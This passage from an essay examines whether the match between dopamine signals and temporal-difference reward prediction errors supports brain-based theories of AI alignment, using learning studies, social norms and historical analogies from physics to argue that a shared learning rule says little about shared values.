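The match between dopamine and reward errors covers only part of how people learn. In *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) point out that "reinforcement learning" means a family of problems and algorithms to a computer scientist, learning from experienced rewards to a psychologist, and a network of brain regions to many neuroscientists. These don't always coincide, because people also learn from reward by using working memory, which holds a few items in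 mind briefly, and the dopamine network has functions other than learning.

Eckstein and colleagues describe a task in which 187 participants of different ages learned about either three or five pictures. When the researchers fitted a standard reinforcement-learning model, the learning rate seemed not to change with age for three pictures, but seemed to rise with age for five. A model that included working memory explained the conflict, because participants had learned the smaller set mostly by remembering the answers. A good fit to a reinforcement-learning model therefore doesn't show that the dopamine system did the learning. Eckstein and colleagues add that infinitely many other algorithms would fit the same behavior equally well, and that the link between dopamine and prediction errors varies considerably with the details of the experiment.

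The TD equation requires a way to recognize the current situation, an ability that could be inborn or learned. An animal born with a concept of juice and one that had to learn it would both show the dopamine burst moving from the juice to the light that predicts it. The match between dopamine and the equation is therefore equally likely whether or not brains learn such concepts from scratch.

**Crude rewards and rich values.** The dopamine match helps explain how a learner comes to value things that aren't rewarding in themselves, such as a light that signals juice. But if the juice stops coming, a TD learner's value estimate for the light falls back to 0, whereas people often go on caring about friends who can no longer do anything for them. Shard theory's defenders could say that by then other shards support the friendship, and Byrnes could point to an innate social reward that continues.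 Either explanation may be right, but the evidence for it would have to come from something other than the match.

Suppose one animal wants juice and another wants the pleasant feeling that juice brings. As long as juice always brings the feeling, both animals can have the same prediction errors on every trial. To find out which one an animal wants, researchers would have to offer a choice that separates the two, such as the feeling without the juice.

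**Rewards and surroundings.** Developers choose an AI system's rewards and training data and can report them, so there is no need to infer them by analogy. Research so far gives reason for doubt. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that social norms and institutions still don't constrain AI systems. According to *Alignment is social*, current methods try to elicit individual preferences and train models to satisfy them, without a well-founded theory of how human societies work. Yet the basic alignment problem of any society is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others.

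If people behave well partly because of the societies they live in, an AI could have our learning rule and even our innate rewards and still lack part of what makes us decent. A defender of the analogy can answer that a language model has read far more about human norms than any person has. This is a serious reply, and it resembles Millidge's view, but the dopamine match supports neither.

### The match as a precedent

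Supporters of brain-based theories can make better use of the dopamine match as a precedent than as direct evidence. It showed that a brain and a machine can share a mechanism closely enough for one equation to describe both, which few people would have taken for granted in 1990. Supporters can argue that the same might happen with whatever produces human values. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive from conceptual analogical reasoning. Used predictively, the precedent could support a prediction about AI; used conceptually, it could only suggest which ideas are worth developing.

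The original dopamine match is a weaker basis for prediction than it looks. Data on animal learning inspired TD methods, so engineers did not arrive at the brain's method independently. Distributional reinforcement learning is a better precedent because it had worked in machines before Dabney and his colleagues looked for signs of it in the dopamine neurons of mice and found them.

Both successes, however, concern how a learner corrects its predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who argues from an analogy's past successes has to say which new cases are similar enough to count. These successes are good precedents for finding another shared learning method but poor ones for finding a shared reward function. Any creature or program that has to predict delayed rewards faces the same problem, and TD learning is a good solution, so evolution and engineers might both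 find it. But squirrels and people haven't evolved the same rewards, and a company has even less reason to choose the ones that evolution gave us.

The best reply is that some aims may be as widely useful as TD learning. Curiosity, which Byrnes thinks an AI may need, could be one. By his own account, though, the social instincts behind kindness are not as widely useful, and they matter most for safety.

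Physics has precedents of both kinds. In 1769 Joseph Priestley argued that the force between charges must weaken with the square of the distance, because a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence on anything inside it. He knew that gravity weakens in this way and has no effect inside a hollow shell of uniform density. He was right, and the similarity he started from was a consequence of the law he inferred.

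In the nineteenth century, some physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks because atoms give off light only at particular frequencies. For years they searched those frequencies for the patterns a vibrating object would produce, but quantum theory eventually gave a different explanation. The similarity was real, but it didn't depend on the feature the physicists inferred from it. The argument from TD learning to human-like values resembles the physicists' argument more than Priestley's, because learners with very different values can share the TD rule.

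### Borrowing methods from the brain

The match can also encourage engineers to borrow methods from the brain. Borrowing needs much less support than prediction does, because engineers can try a method and see whether it works. Philosophers sometimes call an idea plausible to mean that it is worth investigating, without assigning it a probability, and analogies can often establish that much. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives similar advice for reasoning in the other direction, from AI models to the outside world. Researchers who find a mechanism inside a model should use it to form hypotheses they can test in the outside world, not as a substitute for those tests.

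*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a 2022 forum post, made one proposal of this kind: that researchers work out why we trust some people instead of treating human trustworthiness as a black box. A commenter thought the gap between evolved or early-learned behavior and the hard part of alignment was "pretty massive". The dopamine match gives such a project some encouragement but little practical help. Engineers already have TD learning, so finding it in the brain too gives them no new way to make an AI trustworthy. They would have to copy the rewards behind trustworthy behavior, and nobody has identified those rewards.

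Defenders of brain-based theories can answer that the analogy would improve if developers copied more of the brain. If an AI had TD learning, innate drives modeled on our hypothalamus and brainstem, and something like a human childhood, it would share with us the features that the formula for V depends on. An inference from our values to its values would then be much stronger.

Skeptics can accept all of this and still ask what the dopamine match adds. Nearly all of the reason to expect human-like values would come from the copied drives and the copied childhood. Replacing the TD rule with another that learns equally well from reward might make the AI more cautious or less patient, but it would probably weaken the case for human-like values much less than replacing the drives would.
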